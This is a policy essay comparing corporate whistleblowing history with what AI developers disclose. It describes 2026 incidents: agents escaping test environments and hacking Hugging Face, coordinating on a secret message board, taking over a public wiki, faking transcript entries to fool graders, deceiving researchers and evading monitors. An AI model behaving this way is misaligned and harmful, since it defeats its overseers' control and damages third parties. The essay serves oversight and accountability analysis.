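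Suppose that 50 of 100 complaints are true. Twenty of those repeat earlier ones, 12 are too vague to investigate and 10 describe a danger that breaks no rule. The agency finds violations in the other eight, so it confirms only 8% of the complaints although half were true. Settlements can have the opposite effect and make false complaints look true, since a company may settle to avoid the cost of fighting a false accusation.

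No rule required Boeing to disclose its 10-second test. If an employee had accurately reported the test to the FAA before anyone died, the report could well have appeared in the statistics as another complaint in which no violation was found.

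## What AI developers know about their models that outsiders do not

Anyone with an account can ask a released AI model the same question a thousand times and count how often it gives each answer. In that respect, the model is easier to check than Vioxx was. But the public cannot test unreleased models, and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have not released some of their strongest models.

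AI developers have counterparts to all five kinds of information that insiders held in the older cases: test results for models they never released, details of how they train models, records of how their own staff use the models, logs of incidents, and knowledge of disagreements among staff about what is safe to release.

### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). In internal tests, the model had failed to follow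 instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar's summary of the Journal's report (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

OpenAI has publicly confirmed the decision and the general reason for it. The public depends on the Journal's reporting for details of the model's behaviour because it cannot run the model. Outsiders could test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, and guess that its successor, GPT-6.1, had similar faults. But that guess would miss the difference that led OpenAI to judge the older model fit for release and the newer one unfit. The results for GPT-6.1 therefore existed only in internal records.

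The nearest precedent is Merck's protocol 126, the Alzheimer's trial whose details the company never published, but it differs in two large ways. Outsiders could buy Vioxx and, at least in principle, test it. And patients were taking Vioxx while Merck withheld its analysis, whereas OpenAI admitted the failure and kept the model off the market. The admission also benefited OpenAI, because a cancelled launch is good evidence that a company takes its tests seriously. The public still can't tell how many other models narrowly passed.

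OpenAI had already volunteered a worrying result in August, before it released the original Astra. It announced that it "cannot rule out" "critical" cyber capabilities in the model, and that it was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Outsiders can sometimes infer what an unreleased model can do. Mills (2026) recounts in *AI employees sound alarm* that an Anthropic mathematician used a research version of the company's model Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Anyone who can follow the proof can learn a lot from it about the model's mathematical ability, but can't tell from it whether the model cheats on tests.

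### What training rewards

Developers improve their models partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader gives full marks for work that only looks finished, the model may learn to produce such work.

In joint work with OpenAI, the external evaluator Apollo Research found that as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). An outsider can catch a finished model cheating, but only the developer has the training records and the saved copies of the model from different stages of training that are needed to find out when it learned to cheat and what the grader was rewarding at the time.

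Volkswagen's diesels are partly comparable to AI models, because they also behaved differently when tested. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists models' awareness of being evaluated among its reasons for distrusting tests of finished models alone. Moritz Contag's team could find the test-detecting code in a car's engine software, but a model consists mostly of numbers adjusted by training, which contain no readable instruction to behave well during a test.

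Volkswagen's engineers knew what they had built, but an AI developer can know exactly what it rewarded in training without knowing what the model learned. Insiders are then as unaware of any resulting danger as outsiders are. Developers' knowledge of their own training methods can also be incomplete. Outside reviewers' questions about one of Anthropic's risk reports helped the company notice internal miscommunications about how its training might make models' reasoning harder to monitor. This problem is not unique to AI, since Boeing's chief project engineer had similar gaps in his knowledge of MCAS.

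### METR's look inside four companies

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own AI model inside the company, often before or without public release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the most thorough outside account of it, the Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information, including how they used and monitored AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) and what had gone wrong.

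METR examined whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

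It based this on three kinds of evidence:

- **Ability.** METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Where progress was cheap to verify, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were noticeably worse at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an adversary.
- **Motive.** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to seem to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.
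- **Safeguards.** The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitors. Playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private, while the most capable models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and monitors can read it. Monitors that had read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

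That conclusion depends on the written reasoning being honest. METR ran its own experiments to check this, but it also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, which it couldn't verify from the outside. The test of the monitors took place at one of the four companies. METR's main finding was about what agents could plausibly have done in early 2026, with models that the companies have since replaced.

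Readers also have to trust METR about evidence they cannot see. For a separate review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and replies to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR tried to indicate where such evidence influenced its conclusions.

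Facebook's internal research is the closest match to these records, because in both cases only the operator has the logs. But outsiders could survey Facebook's users, or set up fake accounts and see what happened to them. Only a developer's employees interact with an agent used inside the company, unless the agent gets out. Facebook had refused to share its research with academics, whereas these four companies chose to let METR in. This access is still "independence by permission" too, because the companies can refuse it next time.

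### Forty-four incidents

The Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the agents escaped from test environments, gave themselves extra privileges, fabricated results and tried to hide what they had done. METR rated the incidents on how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted and on what it did to avoid detection.

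Of these incidents, only those that companies had reported to METR privately count as insider-held information, because the public could not see them. Some came from system cards and other public reports, and METR caught others itself when agents cheated on its tasks. The total does not measure how often agents misbehave, because it depends on what the companies noticed and chose to pass on.

Engineers could explain in a short memo the stuck valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, which foreshadowed the Three Mile Island accident, but METR believes that a proper investigation of an AI incident could take weeks or months. Investigators would need to run the models, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

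Investigators of an AI incident have one advantage over those studying a reactor accident, which is that they can rerun it, but the developer controls everything they need to do so. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR called for companies to log incidents systematically and for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

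### Employees who fear their own companies' models

On 24 November 2026 Axios published an article by Madison Mills about dissent at Anthropic and OpenAI. More than two dozen unnamed sources said that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some of these employees thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees who knew what a release would involve feared that executives would put profit before safety.

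In their replies, neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's spokesperson denied that staff were worried. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold models back even at a cost, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

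Two dozen sources are much better than one, but colleagues often repeat what they hear from each other, and readers cannot tell how many of the accounts are independent because the article does not name its sources. Mills describes the sources as familiar with the internal debates, and some of the people she quotes on whether to train new models were outside the companies. The phrase "many employees" could mean a majority or a few dozen.

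Some of these claims are easier to check than others. Public statements support the general worry. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment wrote on X that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. The fear about executives is harder to check because it is a prediction about other people's choices. The most useful is the technical claim that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. In the spring, METR had found that monitoring models' reasoning was likely to work. Both could be right, since the models have changed, and an evaluator with access to the newer ones could check whether they hide their reasoning.

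This dissent resembles the dispute inside the FAA over the 737 MAX's rudder cable. Outsiders could not have measured or inferred either disagreement. But the FAA's specialists were arguing about one design and a written regulation, and their objections were on file, where Congress could find them. The AI employees are arguing about models that may never be released, and no regulation defines how safe those models must be. Axios published their fears while the companies were still deciding what to do, whereas the public heard about the rudder cable more than two years after the FAA had certified the aircraft.

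### What developers must disclose

Outsiders learn most of what they know about a model's safety from its system card, in which the developer describes its tests and safeguards. Such documents can reveal internal practices, as when OpenAI disclosed in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that models must now pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

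Several rules now make some disclosure compulsory, at least for the largest developers:

| Rule | What the developer must disclose | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | The public |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use; critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
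| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A safety framework | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | The state |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents; technical documentation on request | The European Commission's AI Office |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | A safety framework and a report on each model's risks | The AI Office, with public summaries where necessary |

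California requires developers to report on a new model when they release it, so a cancelled model like GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't need a report. The state does ask developers about internal use of their models, while the FAA had no comparable requirement for Boeing's simulator. But the developer writes the assessment of internal use, officials get a summary, and the public gets neither the assessment nor the summary.

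The EU AI Act goes furthest on disclosure about training. The EU's AI Office can ask for documentation that includes what a model is designed to optimise for. That may differ from what the model has learned to optimise for, and the developer might not know if it does. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and its preamble mostly leaves out models that a company uses for purely internal processes. A developer that kept its best model in-house could argue that much of the Act did not apply.

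What developers must report depends heavily on how the law defines an incident. Under SB 53, a critical incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Many of METR's 44 incidents would probably not qualify. As under the chemicals law, the company is the first to judge whether it must report.

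None of these rules requires a company to disclose that its staff opposed a release, although California's law protects some employees who report dangers.

### Evaluators with desks inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators saw little. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks developers' safety practices, wrote in 2024 that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators still often had limited access, information and time in January 2026. The time they got before release ranged from less than a week to more than 20 working days.

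In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He cited the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to giving such access without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

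An embedded evaluator becomes an insider but, unlike most insiders, has the job of informing the public. How much the evaluator can disclose depends on the terms agreed with the company, and these differ between the two companies.

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

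OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce, a research organisation, has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers.

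NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that the access appears much more restrictive than Altman promised. Each team gets the material it needs for an agreed question, whereas an employee could follow a suspicion elsewhere. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, but welcomes the choice of partners and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. Teams given a narrow question can miss whatever nobody thought to ask about, as the FAA missed Boeing's 10-second test.

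GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. Pilots of six weeks or four months fall well short of that, but they could be a first step.

The White House accord relies on auditors instead. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, work with an "independent external auditor" to check them, and have a board committee review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means it isn't legally binding.

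The accord originally set no dates. In December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They still have not set a date for an auditor to finish any work. Since the standards come a month after the auditor, the companies will write the rules that the auditor checks, a problem that Facebook's deal with EY also had.

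### Security, trade secrets and independence

Each additional person with access to a frontier model might leak it, or a spy might steal their account. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, has examined how developers can manage this risk. The risk is partly an argument for embedding evaluators with the developer. GovAI argues that embedded evaluators can see more under stronger security controls, because they work on the developer's premises and equipment and don't need to take anything away.

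Evaluators also need to keep private test questions from developers. A developer that sees them can train its model on them, even by accident, which would make the test useless. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) therefore argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that both sides' privacy should be protected. That seems harder to arrange when the evaluator enters the questions into the developer's own computers.

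Trade secrets are the usual reason for redactions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rule is stricter for information from conversations with employees, which Apollo cannot publish unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

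OpenAI has a reasonable case for the rule about conversations, because an employee may be mistaken and a published remark could identify the speaker. But the rule will most affect disagreements and ignored warnings, which often leave little other evidence. At GM, a new lawyer asked why nobody had recalled the Cobalt and got the answer in conversation. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo may say so, and readers will at least know something is missing.

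METR's and Goodfire's independence is harder to establish. METR relies on donors, so a developer can't threaten its income, but the developer can decline to invite it back. A bank can't turn its supervisors away, because they work for a public authority. Goodfire's position is more awkward because the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI had considered buying it for over $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz relays. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down.

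Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow down. Others worry about what evaluators will produce. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues in its title that access is only a start. Apollo Research, which has an obvious interest in embedded evaluation, concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the practice may achieve little if developers give evaluators too few resources or ignore their findings. It suggests that developers state specific safety claims and let evaluators try to disprove them.

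The financial auditors in the fraud study had legal duties and access to the books, yet they revealed only about a tenth of the frauds. Companies can choose lenient auditors, which is one reason to expect little of them. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a remedy in a plan for federal law that would require risk reports every six months and at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. To stop "evaluator shopping", the plan would create a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, according to The Decoder. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor.

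## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 became known

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that a system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its staff had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 events in their own logs and reported it to law enforcement. But they did not know which model the agents ran on, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

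Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. They had been taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Though no person had told them to, they got out and attacked Hugging Face, looking for anything that would help them pass.

Volkswagen's cheating came out in the same order, with outsiders detecting the harm and the company explaining it 16 months later. OpenAI gave its explanation in five days but took much longer to reveal what its staff had noticed before the break-in.

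### Six weeks of announcements

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

- **11–13 July:** The agents break into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces the attack.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** A security alert draws OpenAI's attention to unusual activity on its own systems.
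- **20 July:** OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face has already replaced two of them, and has come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announces that its models were responsible.
- **28 July:** OpenAI adds seven points to its announcement, alongside a 23-page report from Hugging Face.
- **5 August:** At the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI discloses that the agents cooperated through a secret message board.
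- **26 August:** OpenAI publishes its 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, publish a 91-page analysis.

The first announcement, OpenAI (2026), was right about who was responsible but misleading in places. It described the break-in at Hugging Face and then immediately said that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The later timeline shows that the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems and came six days after the agents' last successful attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI's staff saw no connection at first. The announcement also described the more capable of the two models involved as "pre-release", but a week later OpenAI called it a research prototype that it had never intended to release. OpenAI had labelled its findings preliminary, and waiting until it was certain would have delayed the disclosure.

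Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives at other companies were demanding more details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. Four days later, an executive at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed that the agents had also hacked one of its customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI's update that day said the agents had used four accounts on four other services but did not name the services, and its technical report still calls one of them "Organization 1".

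### What OpenAI's staff had seen since May

In May, agents in training had started leaving each other notes on an internal OpenAI system, although they were supposed to work separately. The notes grew into a message board. According to the technical report, people at OpenAI came across the problem three times before the break-in:

1. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
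2. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents that were taking the cybersecurity test and using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
3. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the internal system, responders found that someone had gained an administrator's control of it. They took it offline and tightened its security, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

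Four days after that, the agents were inside Hugging Face.

OpenAI says the leaders handling the July response were not aware of the message board or its significance. Similarly, the engineers at GM who knew that the key turned too easily did not know how this affected the airbags. But OpenAI's explanation fits the June decision less well, because the June responders knew about both the message board and the suspicious network activity. In their defense, agents often cheat on tests, and nobody outside OpenAI had yet reported harm.

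OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, that with hindsight some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The summary mentions what the team saw in May, but the decision of 27 June appears only in the technical report.

The summary also states that OpenAI's current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but nobody without the transcripts can repeat the test behind this claim. OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so they may do less well on new kinds.

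### The terms of the outside investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, in three short visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's published report. It let METR publish only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, though METR's private report had contained more than a hundred, and it removed some context about how it had trained the main model. METR states that, apart from the marked redactions, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

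The limits on the scope of METR's review matter more than the redactions. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the message boards of May, the agents' attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July, the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and how it had investigated. METR therefore could not check OpenAI's account of the three missed warnings, and the public has only OpenAI's word on who inside the company knew what, and when.

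Within those limits, the investigators got better evidence by pointing out gaps in what they were given. On the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected. It later supplied 1,196 more, some of them duplicates, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators took 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

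The transcripts were too long to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and could have lied without the investigators noticing.

Some agents had also tampered with the evidence by faking entries in their transcripts, because they expected an automatic grader to read them. About 7% of the transcripts contained fakes. At Volkswagen, employees deleted documents, whereas here the product under investigation altered its own records. METR found only small, obvious experiments with faking entries, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to find.

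The third weakness is that METR depends on AI companies to invite it to investigate. METR admits in its report that it was concerned it might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. An accident investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to consider whether companies would invite investigators again.

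### What the investigators found

METR reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's summary omits both agent counts.

METR also corrected OpenAI's July statement that the models were after the test's solutions. It found that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had been given a task that was impossible to complete in the permitted way, had found a way to fake the answer, and were acting on the risk that a grader would notice. OpenAI had never switched on the check for faked answers, so the attack would not have helped them.

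OpenAI's summary quotes agents that refused to take part, one of which called the attack "clearly unethical". METR reported that of 533 agents already established on the message board and active during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that it went beyond their task. Someone who read only the summary could easily think refusals were common.

Evidence from both companies supports at least one date. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the attackers on 13 July, and METR saw in OpenAI's transcripts that the agents lost access the same day.

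### Websites that nobody was watching

On 4 September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website. Reuters cited two unnamed sources and a group of researchers who had spotted the activity in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website, used it to collaborate on benchmarks* (2026).

Researcher Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how they rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The agents had been working on a test of web research and spent weeks swapping messages about it, according to Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026).

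Anyone could have read those posts, but outsiders could not see how long OpenAI had known about them. The researchers suggested that the company had found out by June and cut off the agents' access. On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident publicly.

OpenAI's reason was that it classified the two incidents differently. It had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security breach and disclosed it within a day, but treated the wiki incident as misaligned behaviour similar to cases it had already described. It added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. That was true, but the wiki belonged to someone else, who had to deal with thousands of unwanted posts however OpenAI classified the incident.

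Within days, six groups of investigators found agents' activity on more than ten other websites, according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*. Fortune (2026) described a chemistry wiki, built by a high school teacher, that agents had edited nearly 30 times between May and July. Agents had also left a record of their queries for FBI crime data, including one user's access key, on a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions access to a Medicare portal among the incidents it tracks.

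Some of these traces had been public for months. As with the water near DuPont's plant, outsiders could in principle have found them, but they had no reason to look until they learned in July what to look for.

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the first under a new framework for disclosure, according to Forlini (2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). OpenAI had promised the framework the day after the researchers published their report on the wiki.

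### Anthropic's disclosure and a British test

Anthropic disclosed that one of its recent models had gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations, in Euronews' words as quoted by Bot Mutiny. No public investigation on the scale of METR's has examined that case, so it is much harder to compare what Anthropic knew with what it said.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions during its security tests, and that one created fake online identities to get into secure systems (Cai, *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*). Because the institute ran the tests, it had its own records and did not need transcripts from either company. The disclosure also makes it harder to blame the summer's incidents entirely on OpenAI's test environment.

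### Tens of thousands of what?

On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, quotes the article's description of the problem as "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". Parekh describes the events loosely, as models behaving in unexpected ways.

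Neither "security incident" nor "episode" says what to count. The Hugging Face attack alone could produce any of these totals:

| What one counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Attacks on Hugging Face | 1 |
| Agents that took part | About 700 |
| Events in Hugging Face's log of the attack | More than 17,000 |
| Messages and files on the agents' board | More than 70,000 |

"Tens of thousands" could mean a few large episodes, each counted as many smaller ones, or many separate episodes. METR's Frontier Risk Report counted 44 in the spring because it included only documented cases of deliberate misbehaviour.

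The total also depends on how thoroughly the companies searched. After July, OpenAI searched old training records with improved monitors, which would find more events even if the agents' behaviour had not changed. Some of those events may be false alarms, and the monitors will have missed others. There is also no published count of agent runs, so the total can't be converted into a rate. A single batch of the July tests launched tens of thousands of agents, so ten thousand minor rule violations could be a large share of one week's runs or a tiny share of a year's.

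The figure is still a useful measure of how little the public had seen. Even if most of the events were trivial, the companies were examining far more than the handful they had described.

### Who revealed what

| Fact | Known inside OpenAI | Public | Who revealed it | Evidence outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | By 17 July | 16 July | The victim | Hugging Face's logs |
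| OpenAI's agents were responsible | 20 July | 21 July | OpenAI | A server name in Hugging Face's investigation |
| Hack of Modal's customer | No date known | 28 July | A Modal executive | Probably the customer's logs |
| Agents' message board | Late May | 5 August | OpenAI | None known |
| Decision not to stop the test | 27 June | By 26 August | OpenAI | None known |
| Takeover of the German wiki | By June, the researchers suggest | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters | The wiki's edit history |
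| Number of events under investigation | No date known | 26 September | Axios | None known |

OpenAI took one day to disclose its role in the break-in, about ten weeks to disclose the message board and, if the researchers are right, at least two months to acknowledge the wiki. No named employee publicly disclosed any of these facts, though Reuters' two unnamed sources may have been insiders.

Outsiders found what the agents did on other people's systems, but could not have found what they did on OpenAI's. Between 13 and 19 July, for example, agents gained full control of one of the company's research clusters, and the public knows this because OpenAI chose to publish it. Hugging Face might eventually have identified OpenAI from the server name, but only OpenAI's records could rule out an outside attacker using the company's equipment. "We're relying on the goodwill of OpenAI to tell us what's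 happening," the computer scientist Toby Walsh told SBS News.

### California's lawsuit

In a letter of 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked when OpenAI had learned of the wiki takeover and whether METR and Redwood had been free to see the agents' logs for the whole period (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026), but a company is not obliged to answer a senator's letter.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and sued the company on 16 November. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety and of being a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the community at large. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the challenged practices.

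*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The three missed warnings are the best evidence for that, although they must have been less clear in June than they are now. To settle the question, a court would want the messages in which the on-call staff discussed whether to stop the test. The state could demand these messages in discovery, which would give the public its first check on OpenAI's account of who knew about the message board, but a settlement could keep them private.

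The complaint also says that the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company lacks transparency. Yet some of the complaint's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications, including an October report that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer, as Meta's lawyers allegedly did after Haugen's leak.

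OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards and its disclosure framework, and said it would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. The British tests support the point that other labs' models misbehave too, but this does not address the allegation that OpenAI's own safeguards were inadequate.

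### The European Commission's inquiries

OpenAI had sent European regulators an incident report about the German wiki by 7 September, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026). The next day, Euronews (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were calling on the Commission's AI Office to act urgently.

By mid-October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny reports that it did this after judging the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient. OpenAI's account was similarly insufficient for the public, who could not demand a better one.

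Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's exemption for research and testing could apply, because about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, so the exemption might not protect the company completely.

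*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that formal cases could open in December or slip into January, and that a company that broke the rules could face a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Neither company had commented publicly on the possible cases. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing their replies to its questions, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Those replies have made the Commission's staff insiders too, and the public won't learn what the companies said until the staff or a court discloses it.

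## Whether AI employees can report what they know

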